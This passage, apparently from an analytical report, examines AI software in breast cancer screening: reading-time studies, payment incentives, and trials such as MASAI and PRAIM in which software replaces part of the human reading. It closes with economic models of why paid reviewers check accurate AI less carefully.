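In December 2018, the FDA cleared a deep-learning version, which iCAD sold as ProFound AI. The clearance document, reproduced by Innolitics, describes a study of 24 radiologists and 260 cases, 65 of them cancers. With the software, the radiologists' reading time fell by 52.7% and their sensitivity rose from 77.0% to 85.0%. iCAD's *Form 10-K* for 2018 also reports a 6.9% improvement in specificity, but the clearance document describes specificity only as no worse.

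Academic researchers have generally found smaller savings. Eun Young Chae and colleagues in Seoul tested a program they had developed, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Adding CAD to DBT can cut reading time by 14%* (2018). In *Comparisons between artificial intelligence computer-aided detection synthesized mammograms and digital mammograms*, radiologists read tomosynthesis with either an ordinary two-dimensional mammogram or an AI-enhanced flat image.

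| Study | Readers | Reading time | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, 2017 approval | 20 | 29.2% shorter | 0.841 without software, 0.850 with it |
| Innolitics, 2018 clearance | 24 | 52.7% shorter | 0.795 without, 0.852 with |
| Chae and colleagues | 4 | 14% shorter (72 to 62 seconds) | 0.776 without, 0.778 with |

Reading time fell by only 7% with the AI-enhanced flat image, from 99 to 92 seconds, and accuracy improved. AuntMinnie's *iCAD highlights breast cancer studies at RSNA 2016* (2016) reports that reading time fell by 23.5% with iCAD's software in a pilot study by Corinne Balleyguier, with six radiologists and 80 cases.

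Radiologists could save much more time by not reading the tomosynthesis slices. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated synthesized mammography as a standalone alternative to digital mammography*, twelve readers averaged 122.6 seconds for tomosynthesis plus an ordinary mammogram and 57.5 seconds for an AI-generated flat image alone, a 53% reduction. But they averaged 55.4 seconds for an ordinary mammogram alone. The saving came from leaving out the slices, and a clinic could save as much time by not using tomosynthesis.

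In *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, AI reduced the average tomosynthesis reading time from 41 seconds to 36. Reading time fell by 19% for radiologists who could click on a finding to go straight to its slice, and by 4% for those who could not. Most of the benefit seems to have come from easier navigation. But among radiologists with this feature, reading time fell most, by 30%, for the examinations that the software scored as least suspicious. Spending less time on these examinations is sensible if the scores are right, but it also means that radiologists are likely to look most briefly at examinations where the software has missed a cancer.

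In the Norwegian trial, two radiologists read each examination independently, so researchers could compare the one who caught a cancer with the one who missed it. When the cancer was a star-shaped mass visible only on tomosynthesis, radiologists who caught it in one part of the trial spent a median of 224 seconds on the examination, compared with 58.5 seconds for those who missed it. Much of that gap arises because radiologists who notice a cancer stop to examine it. But in 13 of 28 cases where the cancer was clear enough to act on, the radiologist who missed it spent less time than on a typical normal examination, and so probably never noticed the cancer. Faster reading could make such misses more common, while accurate marks from the software could prevent them, so the net effect depends on how good the software is.

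Time pressure might also make radiologists rely more on the scores, which are easy to misread. The developers of ProFound AI calibrated its scores to a population in which half the women have cancer, so a score of 80% multiplies the odds of cancer by four. If five in 1,000 women have cancer, a woman with that score has about a 2% chance of having it.

### What 20 seconds is worth

The change in incentive is easier to see in numbers. A practice's yearly gain from the software, before paying for it, is

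N × (fee + value of one second × seconds saved)

where N is the number of mammograms a year, and seconds saved is negative if the software slows reading down. The example below uses these assumptions:

- The practice reads 50 mammograms a day for 250 days, or 12,500 a year.
- Every insurer pays the $15 add-on, with no adjustment for inflation since 2001.
- A radiologist's time costs the practice $250 an hour.
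- The practice earns $40 for each reading and can do 24 an hour.

| Software and payment | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Adds 20 seconds per case, with a $15 fee | $170,000 |
| Adds 20 seconds per case, no fee | −$17,000 |
| Saves 20 seconds per case, no fee, practice pays for fewer hours | $17,000 |
| Saves 20 seconds per case, no fee, practice fills the hours with more readings | $67,000 |

The add-on alone brings in $187,500, which easily covers the extra time radiologists spent using early CAD. Without the fee, software that slows reading loses the practice money even if the software is free. Software that saves 20 seconds per case frees 69 hours a year, enough to read about 1,670 more mammograms.

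If a radiologist's time costs $250 an hour, software would have to save 3.6 minutes per case to be worth as much as the $15 fee. The whole reading takes only 2.8 minutes, so under these assumptions even software that eliminated the radiologist's work would not save enough in staff costs to replace the fee. If the practice uses the time for more readings, each hour brings in $960, and saving 56 seconds per case is enough. Under bundled payment, practices therefore gain much more from reading additional mammograms than from cutting hours, and they earn nothing extra for spending the saved time on difficult cases.

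The practice can earn this money only if more women are waiting for mammograms. If the radiologists work for an outside group, that group may collect the reading fees while the hospital pays for the software. Lauren Nicola, who chairs the American College of Radiology's economics commission, described this problem to Hall (2026) on *The Reading Room Podcast*. The hospital sometimes buys the AI, physicians use it and patients may pay for it, so it is hard to say who should see a return.

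### Charging the patient

Some clinics have found another source of income by charging women for the AI. Allegretto's *Experts call for CPT codes for imaging AI reimbursement* reports that practices typically charged $40 to $100, according to Sandy Coffta of the billing company Healthcare Administrative Partners. The Affordable Care Act requires insurers to cover the full cost of annual screening mammograms, but not the AI, and Coffta warned that insurers were unlikely to pay for it even if billed.

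This charge works like the old add-on fee, except that the patient pays it, and pays more than Medicare ever did. If one in four women at the practice in the example paid $40, the practice would collect $125,000 a year, nearly twice what it could earn by using the saved time to read more mammograms. It would collect this even if the software did not make reading any faster, so speed was not the only way to profit from detection software after bundling.

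Allegretto cites research suggesting that AI raises cancer detection by up to 20%, the same figure that early CAD's supporters used. Results from women who choose to pay need particular caution, because these women may differ from those who decline. If six in 1,000 paying women had cancer, compared with five in 1,000 of the others, and radiologists found 80% of the cancers in both groups, they would detect 4.8 per 1,000 among the paying women and 4.0 per 1,000 among the rest. The clinic could then advertise a 20% higher detection rate, even if the software had made no difference.

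A clinic that charges for AI also has a conflict of interest, because it advises women on whether the ordinary reading is enough and earns more if they decide it isn't. Kelsey Hampton of the Susan G. Komen foundation told Allegretto that many women may not know whether their clinic offers AI, and suggested they ask their doctor how the developers trained it. In an episode presented by Hall in October 2026, breast radiologists were still discussing whether patients should pay for AI at all.

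Other hospitals absorb the cost to stand out from competitors. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) reports that a shortage of radiologists is leading hospitals to buy AI to increase capacity, not to replace readers. Large hospital groups and imaging chains probably have an advantage, because they can spread much of the work of adopting the software over many sites. Christoph Wald, who chairs the American College of Radiology's board, told Hall that a practice has to check the software on its own patients, connect it to older systems, train staff and monitor the results. A small practice has to do all this for a few thousand mammograms.

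### American payment at the end of 2026

MedScout, a data company, also concluded from its figures that payment by insurers determines which imaging AI becomes widely used. Medicare still pays no separate fee for AI in mammography, and Coffta said the bundled codes may rule out charging separately for it.

Medicare's administrators have a more general objection to paying for detection aids. Nicola told Hall that Medicare already pays radiologists to find lung nodules when it pays for a chest scan, so it will not pay separately for software that finds them. The argument is even stronger for screening mammography, whose only purpose is to find cancer. The FDA has cleared hundreds of imaging programs, but only a few have the kind of permanent billing code that insurers routinely pay.

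The American Medical Association's 2027 set of billing codes, known as CPT, includes 299 new codes, ten of them for AI, according to Twenter (2026), in *AMA releases CPT 2027 code set with 299 new codes*. A code lets a clinic describe a service on a bill, but each insurer decides whether to pay for it.

Medicare has been more willing to pay for software that identifies urgent cases. Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026) reports that hospitals can receive an add-on payment from October 2026 for an Aidoc program that checks body scans for acute problems. The payment lasts three years and covers only eligible inpatients, so it does not apply to screening. Sorting urgent cases changes when a radiologist sees a scan, which is easier to distinguish from the reading Medicare already pays for. But like the 2001 CAD fee, the payment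 depends on using the software.

Payment also depends on where a patient has the examination. Nicola explained that Medicare's budget for physicians' fees is capped, so money for a new service has to come from other services. Hospital outpatient departments are paid under a different system without a similar cap, and AI that takes measurements from images has had more success there. *CMS Reverses Decision and Issues New Outpatient CPT Code for Ultrasound-Based QTscan* (Hall, 2026) reports that the 2027 outpatient rule includes a new code for QTscan, a breast ultrasound device. But that payment is for a separate diagnostic examination, not for help reading a mammogram.

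The 2027 physician fee schedule, which Medicare's administrator, CMS, issued on 4 November 2026, adds to the pressure to read faster. Medicare sets each fee by multiplying a value assigned to the service by a dollar amount. *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake, 2026) reports that this amount will fall from $33.40 to $32.63 for most physicians. If nothing else about the fee changes, a radiologist who reads 50 Medicare mammograms a day would have to read about one more to earn the same. Saving 20 seconds on each of the 50 would free nearly 17 minutes, enough to read six more.

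### More cases or harder ones

The financial incentives and the FDA's reasoning both suggest that radiologists would use the time saved to read more cases. The timing experiments cannot show whether this happened, because radiologists read a fixed set of old cases and had no further patients waiting. A radiologist who spends less time on low-scoring examinations could spend more on difficult ones, move on to the next patient, or go home earlier.

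Radiologists may also spend some of the time they save supervising the software. Nicola said that evaluating and monitoring AI takes radiologists away from work that earns money, and that Medicare should pay for this oversight. A practice that counts only the seconds saved per mammogram will overlook the hours spent on supervision.

Clinics already have records that could show where the time goes. Using report signing times, as Schwartz and colleagues did, researchers could compare radiologists' work before and after a clinic bought the software to see whether they signed more reports each day or spent longer on suspicious cases.

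## Trials in which software replaces part of the human reading

European screening programmes have deliberately used software to reduce human reading. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, and interval cancers did not become more common. This is the strongest evidence so far against the view that less human reading means worse care.

MASAI tested a planned reduction in human reading, in which a screening programme decides in advance which mammograms will get fewer readings and then counts the cancers that radiologists miss. In an unplanned reduction, radiologists read less carefully than expected, and nobody decides on the change or records it. A planned reduction can also lead to an unplanned one if the remaining reader starts to rely on the software.

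### CAD in place of a second radiologist

British researchers tested whether early CAD could replace the second reader. *CAD boosts single reading of mammograms* (Ridley, 2006) describes a study led by Fiona Gilbert in which eight radiologists re-read 10,267 mammograms from 1996. Two people had originally read each mammogram, and in the study one radiologist read it with CAD. The single readers found 15% more cancers, according to Health Imaging, but also recalled 32% more women. They may have recalled women more freely because no patient would come back for tests.

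Gilbert's next study, CADET II, involved real screening decisions at three English centres. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports that the trial randomly assigned 31,057 women to double reading, to one reader with CAD, or to both. Of every 30 women, 28 were assigned to both, so the trial mainly compared the two methods on the same mammograms.

In the United States, Matthew Gromet compared 112,413 double readings at his practice, Charlotte Radiology, with 118,808 readings by one radiologist with CAD.

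| | CADET II: two readers | CADET II: one reader with CAD | Gromet: two readers | Gromet: one reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 7.06 | 7.02 | 4.46 | 4.20 |
| Sensitivity | 87.7% | 87.2% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Recall rate | 3.4% | 3.9% | 11.9% | 10.6% |

In CADET II, double reading found 199 cancers and one reader with CAD found 198. Both methods found 170 of the same cancers, and each found nearly 30 that the other missed, for a total of 227. The researchers used this total to calculate sensitivity, but it leaves out cancers that both methods missed, so both sensitivity figures are too high. CAD led to about five more recalls per 1,000 women. Gilbert told Madden Yee (2008), in *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading*, that programmes using CAD should add arbitration to keep recalls low.

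In Gromet's study, single readers using CAD found fewer cancers per 1,000 women than double readers did. Their sensitivity was higher only because the women they screened had fewer known cancers, about 4.6 per 1,000 compared with 5.1. Diagnostic Imaging's *Breast screening trial favors computer-aided detection* (2008) presented the results as showing that CAD was more sensitive than double reading. Replacing the second reader with CAD probably suited the practice financially, because Medicare paid a fee for CAD.

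Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) reviewed this research for Sweden's health technology agency in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*. They found four relevant studies, rated all except CADET II as low quality, and concluded that the evidence was insufficient to say whether one radiologist with CAD was as accurate as two. CADET II tested only experienced readers, who each read more than 5,000 mammograms a year. Nearly every mammogram in the trial also had a double reading, so the trial could not show how carefully someone reads when nobody else will check.

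CADET II seems to conflict with the American finding that CAD did not help radiologists reading alone find more cancers. A second reader raises detection by 4% to 14%, according to Madden Yee, so software that could replace one should have produced a similar gain in American clinics. The two results are compatible if the gain was small, since Lehman and colleagues could not rule out an increase of up to 15%. The British readers may also have used the marks better than American radiologists did in routine work.

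### How MASAI divides the reading

MASAI used a deep-learning program called Transpara. One radiologist read the examinations it scored from 1 to 9, about 90% of the total, and two read those it scored 10. The radiologists saw its marks only on examinations scored 8 or more.

Ordinary double reading of 1,000 women takes 2,000 readings. Under MASAI's rule, about 900 women need one reading and 100 need two, which makes 1,100 readings, or 45% fewer. The actual reduction was 44.2%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*

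In the MASAI trial, the software both reduced the number of readings and helped radiologists read the most suspicious mammograms. The trial tested these two uses together, so it cannot show what would happen if a screening programme removed one reader and gave the other no help.

### What happened to the women in MASAI

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the new arrangement or to ordinary double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026.

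| | With software | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are the most important result for judging whether the reduction was safe, because they include the cancers that a careless reader would miss. The researchers had decided beforehand that the new arrangement would pass if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the software group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. MASAI therefore passed narrowly, but it did not prove that the software reduces interval cancers. The interval cancers in the software group tended to be less dangerous: 38 were larger than two centimetres or otherwise at stage T2 or above, compared with 48 under double reading.

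The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. Per 1,000 women, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers with the software, but only 0.2 fewer cancers appeared before the next screen. Radiologists would probably have found many of the others at a later screen, and some may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused symptoms. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, argues that the benefit is genuine, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Finding such cancers early often helps, but MASAI did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

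These results already include the effects of any automation bias among the Swedish radiologists. Some of them may have skimmed low-scoring mammograms. The results cannot rule out such an unplanned loss of attention, but they are good evidence that it did not cancel the software's benefit during the trial.

### PRAIM and the radiologists' choice

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and software from the German company Vara helped them in two ways.

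The software labelled the least suspicious 57% of examinations "normal" in the radiologist's list of cases. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist read these without help, and a warning marking the suspicious area appeared only if they were about to clear the woman. The radiologist could accept or reject the warning.

This design avoids much of the distraction that early CAD caused. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077 of them, and 204 women turned out to have cancer. That is one cancer for every 11 warnings, compared with the earlier estimate of at most one for every 330 marks from early CAD. Eisemann and colleagues say that the radiologists would otherwise have missed all 204. That may be an overestimate, since the other radiologist could still have raised concerns about a woman the first had cleared.

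The comparison with ordinary reading is weaker than MASAI's because radiologists chose when to use the software, one examination at a time. Some read the "normal" examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual program for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, and because notes made in different programs did not display well at consensus meetings.

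To see the problem, suppose a radiologist reads 60 "normal" examinations with the software and 40 others without it. Nearly all the cancers will be among the 40, so the software will appear to reduce detection even if it has no effect. Eisemann and colleagues learned about the switching while the study was under way and had to change their analysis. They gave most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without the software, given the two radiologists involved and whether the label was "normal". This changed the results considerably:

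| Per 1,000 women | With software | Without software | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +18% |
| Recalls, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The adjustment accounts for more than half of the reported gain in detection, and for the finding that recalls did not rise. It was necessary, and it passed several checks, including one in which a pretend intervention had almost no effect. But it cannot correct for a choice that depended on something nobody recorded, such as how the image looked at first glance. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

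The extra cancers were mostly DCIS, as with early CAD. DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, but that increase could be due to chance. The 2025 report does not include interval cancers, which take two to three years to appear.

### Were the "normal" mammograms read less carefully?

PRAIM also provides some evidence about radiologists' attention. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled "normal", 30 seconds on those with no label, and 99 seconds on those that set off the safety net. Vara's viewer had a separate list where radiologists could go through the "normal" examinations one after another. The product made it easier to read these examinations less thoroughly, although nobody had decided that they should be read that way. The times do not prove that radiologists were less thorough, because healthy breasts are quicker to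 read anyway and the researchers could not time readings in the other viewer.

A more informative result is that radiologists found cancer less often in "normal" examinations in the software group (20 in 154,891) than in the comparison group (25 in 107,164). At the comparison group's rate, they would have found about 36 cancers in the software group. We would expect this shortfall if the label made radiologists less careful.

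However, radiologists in the two groups sent almost the same share of "normal" examinations to a consensus meeting, 5.2% and 5.1%, which suggests they were still looking for problems. A radiologist who noticed something odd in Vara's viewer may have switched to the other program for a closer look, which could have moved the cancer into the comparison group. With only 45 cancers in total, chance may also explain part of the gap. The label's effect would be worth testing in a study that assigns it at random.

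Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the "normal" label "may exploit automation bias" to reduce false alarms, since radiologists may be less inclined to recall a woman whose mammogram carries it. That is useful when the label is right, but the same tendency would make radiologists more likely to miss a cancer when the label is wrong.

### Replacing the second reader

In Britain, researchers have studied software as a replacement for one of the two readers. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. They combined the first reader's original decision with the result from Google's program, then asked pairs of readers to settle the cases where the two differed, as they would in normal work.

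Screen readings fell by 46%, after allowing for examinations the program could not handle, but arbitrations rose by 53% overall and more than doubled at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time would still fall by 40% if an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

The arbitrators clearly judged cases for themselves instead of just approving the program's results. Before arbitration, 88.2% of women without cancer had been cleared by both the first reader and the program. Arbitration raised the share cleared to 96.8%, sparing about 3,900 women an unnecessary recall. But the arbitrators also overruled the program on 93 women who did have cancer, most of whom were diagnosed between screenings or at the next one. In 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers could check, the program had not marked the cancer correctly, so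 the arbitrators had good reason to doubt it.

Human arbitration also removed most of the extra detection that simulations had predicted. Kelly and colleagues calculated that replacing the second reader with the same version of Google's program would raise detection by 17.7%. In Warren and colleagues' study, which used real arbitrators, detection rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. The two studies used different groups of women, but the contrast suggests that simulations poorly predict what people will do with a program's advice.

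In the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, reviewers re-examined the mammograms of 1,345 women whom the software had flagged and two readers had cleared. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, they recalled 55 of these women and found 11 more cancers. They spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the cases. In a simulation, the software saved an estimated 31% of the work if one arbitrator decided the disputed cases, but 19% if three did.

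A higher recall rate can also cancel out the time saved, because examining a recalled woman takes far longer than reading a mammogram. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that if Norway's recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, it would add 4.6 years of radiologists' work annually, more than replacing one of the two readers would save.

Denmark's Capital Region already uses software routinely. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that screening there found more cancers, with fewer false alarms and a third less reading. The figures compare different periods, so other changes may have contributed. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises caution about before-and-after results, and notes that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one program, has shown an increase in detection.

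England began a much larger test on 23 November 2026. It will test whether software can replace the second reader at 30 sites (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026). The programme will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

### Leaving some mammograms unread

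A Spanish study, AITIC, went further and let software clear low-risk women with no human reading. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues compared this approach with double reading among 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose, but recalls rose by 14.8%, which exceeded the limit the researchers had set, according to a summary on the French cancer website cancer.fr. Detection and recalls rose on two-dimensional mammograms but stayed about the same on tomosynthesis.

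| | Change in reading workload | Cancers found per 1,000 | Change in recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | −44% | 5.0 to 6.4 | 2.0% to 2.2% of women (first 80,033 women) |
| Capital Region, Denmark | −33.5% | 7.0 to 8.2 | −20.5% |
| AITIC, Spain | −63.6% | 6.3 to 7.3 | +14.8% |
| London centres (past mammograms) | −46%, before counting arbitration | 7.6 to 7.8 | 4.2% to 3.9% of women |
| GEMINI, Scotland (partly simulated) | Up to −31% | 9.7 to 10.7 | −0.8% |

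PRAIM's figures show why leaving some mammograms unread is tempting. Radiologists read the 154,891 "normal" examinations in the software group and found about one cancer per 7,700 women, recalling 95 women for each cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that if nobody had read these examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than under ordinary double reading, and recalls 15% lower.

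If radiologists find so few cancers in these mammograms, a programme could reasonably decide to stop reading them and use the radiologists' time elsewhere. That would be better than keeping the human reading as a formality, because the programme could tell women about the change and measure what happened. But it would also remove the only people who could notice that the software had started to fail on these mammograms. Radiologists could still read a random sample of the cleared mammograms to check for this.

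### What American clinics did not have

The European programmes stated in advance how much human reading they would cut. American clinics introduced CAD on the understanding that radiologists would read as fully as before, so nobody set a limit on how far radiologists could safely reduce their attention.

MASAI's researchers also followed the women in both groups and counted the cancers that appeared later. Medicare paid for each use of CAD without asking for results. American researchers eventually did similar follow-up through cancer registries, but only for some clinics, and mostly after those clinics had bought CAD.

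Payment also differed, because a public screening service gains nothing each time it runs the software, and the same health system usually pays for unnecessary recalls and for treating cancers that radiologists miss. It still has a strong motive to save labour. Warren and colleagues report that Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. A health service with that shortage might accept software that is only just good enough. But the Royal College of Radiologists warns in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that the English trial will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

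Most of the programmes also kept enough people to take over when the software could not read a mammogram, which happened often. The software in the London study excluded 8.7% of women, for reasons such as breast implants or an unusual number of images. In GEMINI, a computer fault kept the software from receiving the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those in the study. These women still had their normal double reading, which a programme would have struggled to provide if it had dismissed half its readers.

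These differences occurred together, so we cannot tell which mattered most. The newer software is also much more accurate than early CAD, which alone could explain much of the better outcome.

### Vigilance, software updates and payment per case

MASAI and PRAIM each recruited women for about 20 months, while the software was still new to many of the radiologists. People may become less careful after years of seeing the software get nearly everything right. In GEMINI and the London study, the first readers never worked under the reduced arrangement, so the estimated savings depend on them reading just as well without a human second reader.

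If radiologists became less vigilant when reading low-risk women's examinations, the lapse would be hard to detect. At PRAIM's rate, a radiologist who cleared 5,000 "normal" examinations a year without looking at them would miss less than one cancer a year that a careful reading would have found. This would hardly change the radiologist's own results, so a programme would need to combine results from many radiologists over several years, or insert examinations with known cancers into the list as a test.

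Software updates can also change how many women with cancer get a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one, on past Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the mammograms of about 13% of these women with the older version and 6.5% with the newer one. The next update might not be an improvement, and a programme that installs any update is no longer using the arrangement that the trial tested. Vara updated its underlying models three times during PRAIM. In Aberdeen, by contrast, the researchers paused changes to the X-ray machines, because such changes can affect how the software performs.

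None of these studies tested what happens when radiologists earn more by reading faster. At PRAIM's median times, a radiologist could read 225 examinations labelled "normal" in an hour, or 120 unlabelled ones. With a flat fee per reading, the "normal" examinations would pay nearly twice as much per hour, and cutting their reading time from 16 seconds to eight would double that hourly pay. MASAI took place in a public programme without this incentive, so we cannot infer from its results whether American radiologists paid this way would read as carefully.

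## When paid reviewers look less closely, in theory and experiment

Economic theory predicts that people paid per case will check a machine's work less carefully as the machine improves. Experiments support part of this prediction. Recruiters spent less time on each decision with accurate AI than with mediocre AI, but their accuracy differed little. In several experiments, people lost more by giving too little weight to AI that was right than by relying on AI too much. None of these experiments compared radiologists who used the same software but were paid differently.

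### Paying for cases when nobody measures care

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) try to explain why employers often pay fixed wages when they could pay for results. Most jobs combine work that is easy to measure with work that is not. Paying for the measured part makes people work harder at it but also draws their attention away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may drill basic skills and neglect creative thinking, and factory workers paid per item may make more items but of lower quality.

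In mammography, anyone can count the examinations a radiologist finishes, but care is very hard to observe. Suppose a clinic can pay for readings but not for care. If the radiologist does not mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best payment per reading is

payment = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of one more reading, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of care. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of care the radiologist gives up to do one more reading, and it comes from their costs of effort. If another reading is worth $40 and the care lost to it is worth $30, the clinic should pay $10 per reading. If the lost care is worth $40, the clinic should pay a salary and nothing per reading.

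In their most extreme result, the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, and the worker can shift attention freely between tasks. Any payment for the measured work, however small, then leads the worker to neglect the unmeasured work completely, so a fixed wage is best. This result depends on people being willing to do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage and to divide it as the employer asks.

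Radiologists are not that extreme. In the United States they receive a flat sum per reading and still find more than 80% of cancers, so they take a lot of care that nobody pays for separately. More plausibly, payment per case makes radiologists somewhat faster and less careful than a salary would. This suggests that a clinic could get more careful reading by paying less per case and more in salary, even without a way to measure care.

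But the flat fee existed before the software, so it cannot by itself explain why a radiologist would become less careful once a clinic buys AI. The explanation also depends on how the software changes the reward for looking carefully.

### What a careful look is worth to the reviewer

The expected financial value to a reviewer of looking harder at one case is

chance of cancer × share of cancers the machine misses × chance that a miss is traced and punished × penalty × gain in detection

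The example below uses invented numbers, although the cancer rate and the penalty are close to the American figures for cancer detection and malpractice judgments given earlier:

- Five in 1,000 women have cancer.
- A missed cancer has a 2% chance of costing the reviewer $300,000.
- Looking harder raises the chance of spotting a cancer by 10 percentage points.

Without a machine, every cancer depends on the reviewer, so looking harder is worth 0.005 × 0.02 × $300,000 × 0.1 = $3.00. With a machine that marks 85% of cancers, looking harder is as effective as before but matters only for the other 15%, so its value falls to 15% of $3.00, or $0.45.

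Whether the reviewer looks carefully depends on what the extra time costs. A radiologist who earns $40 per reading and can do 24 an hour gives up about 27 cents for each extra second. A careful look worth $3.00 therefore justifies 11 more seconds, and one worth $0.45 justifies less than two. Payment per case raises the cost of a careful look, so the reviewer has less reason to take one once the machine has lowered its value.

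A human colleague has a similar effect. If a second radiologist finds 80% of cancers, a careful look is worth only $0.60 to the first. European readers have therefore always had a weaker financial motive to look carefully than a radiologist working alone. Replacing one of two readers with software of similar accuracy would hardly change that motive.

The example also assumes that the reviewer acts on every correct mark. In the British trial of early CAD, readers dismissed about half of the correct marks on cancers they had missed unaided. If half of the marked cancers still depend on a careful look, then so do 57.5% of all cancers (the 15% that are unmarked plus half of the 85% that are marked), and looking harder is worth $1.73. Early CAD marked so many healthy spots that radiologists had to keep judging for themselves. More accurate software reduces the motive to look carefully much further.

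Different remedies change different terms in the formula. Each row below starts from $0.45 and changes one thing:

| Change | Term it affects | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Trace missed cancers to the reviewer ten times as often | Chance of being traced, from 2% to 20% | $4.50 |
| Double the penalty | Penalty, from $300,000 to $600,000 | $0.90 |
| Improve training or viewing tools | Gain in detection, from 10 to 20 points | $0.90 |
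| Give reviewers only higher-risk cases | Chance of cancer, from 0.5% to 2% | $1.80 |
| Point out cases of a kind the machine handles badly | Share missed, from 15% to 60% in those cases | $1.80 |
| Pay by the hour | None, but extra seconds no longer cost the reviewer fees | $0.45 |

How closely a reviewer looks depends on the share of cancers they believe the software misses. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who misjudge how capable their AI is, and argues that such mistakes help determine whether better AI leads to better results. A radiologist who thinks the software misses 5% of cancers, when it misses 15%, would value a careful look at 15 cents. Some readers overrated early CAD in this way in the experiment where it missed most of the cancers.

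### Paying people to check a reliable machine

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. As an AI makes fewer mistakes, its owner has to pay more to keep people checking it properly. In the example above, the penalty would have to rise from $300,000 to $2 million to restore the original $3.00 incentive. If the machine missed only 1% of cancers, the penalty would have to be $30 million, which no employer could collect from a radiologist.

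According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm might respond by delaying adoption of the better AI, using the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. Bastani and Cachon also conclude that an AI with predictable weaknesses is cheaper to oversee than one that is equally good at everything, because people know where to look. iCAD's first tomosynthesis software had such a weakness, since it could not detect calcifications.

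Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved a more general version of the result. In a simple case of their model, the reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1 and catches that share of the AI's errors. The effort costs the reviewer e²/2. The AI is wrong on a share p of tasks, and the employer pays R for each correct answer. Effort then earns the reviewer an extra R × p × e. After subtracting its cost, the reviewer does best by choosing e = R × p. To have half of the errors caught, the employer must therefore pay R = 0.5/p:

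| AI's error rate | Payment per correct answer | Reviewer's cost of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0.125 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.125 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.125 |

The units are arbitrary. The work is equally hard in every row, but the payment grows a hundredfold because nearly all of it rewards answers the AI got right by itself. Yin and colleagues show that the required payment grows without limit under any rule based only on accuracy. The same is true of spot checks of ordinary cases, since a reviewer who just accepts the AI's answers will pass nearly all of them.

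They propose planting tasks with deliberately wrong AI answers and paying the reviewer a bonus for correcting them. If 5% of tasks are planted and the bonus is 10, the reviewer again catches half of the errors, and the bonuses cost only 0.25 per task however accurate the AI is. The reviewer must not be able to tell planted tasks from real ones without checking them, so Yin and colleagues suggest using the AI's own past mistakes, which look natural.

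Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing survey and protein data, with simulated reviewers who behaved as the model assumes, so we do not know how well it works with human reviewers. It would also be awkward to use in screening. If 5% of the mammograms on a radiologist's list were planted cancers, they would outnumber real cancers ten to one. Readers might then search harder, but they might also recall more healthy women.

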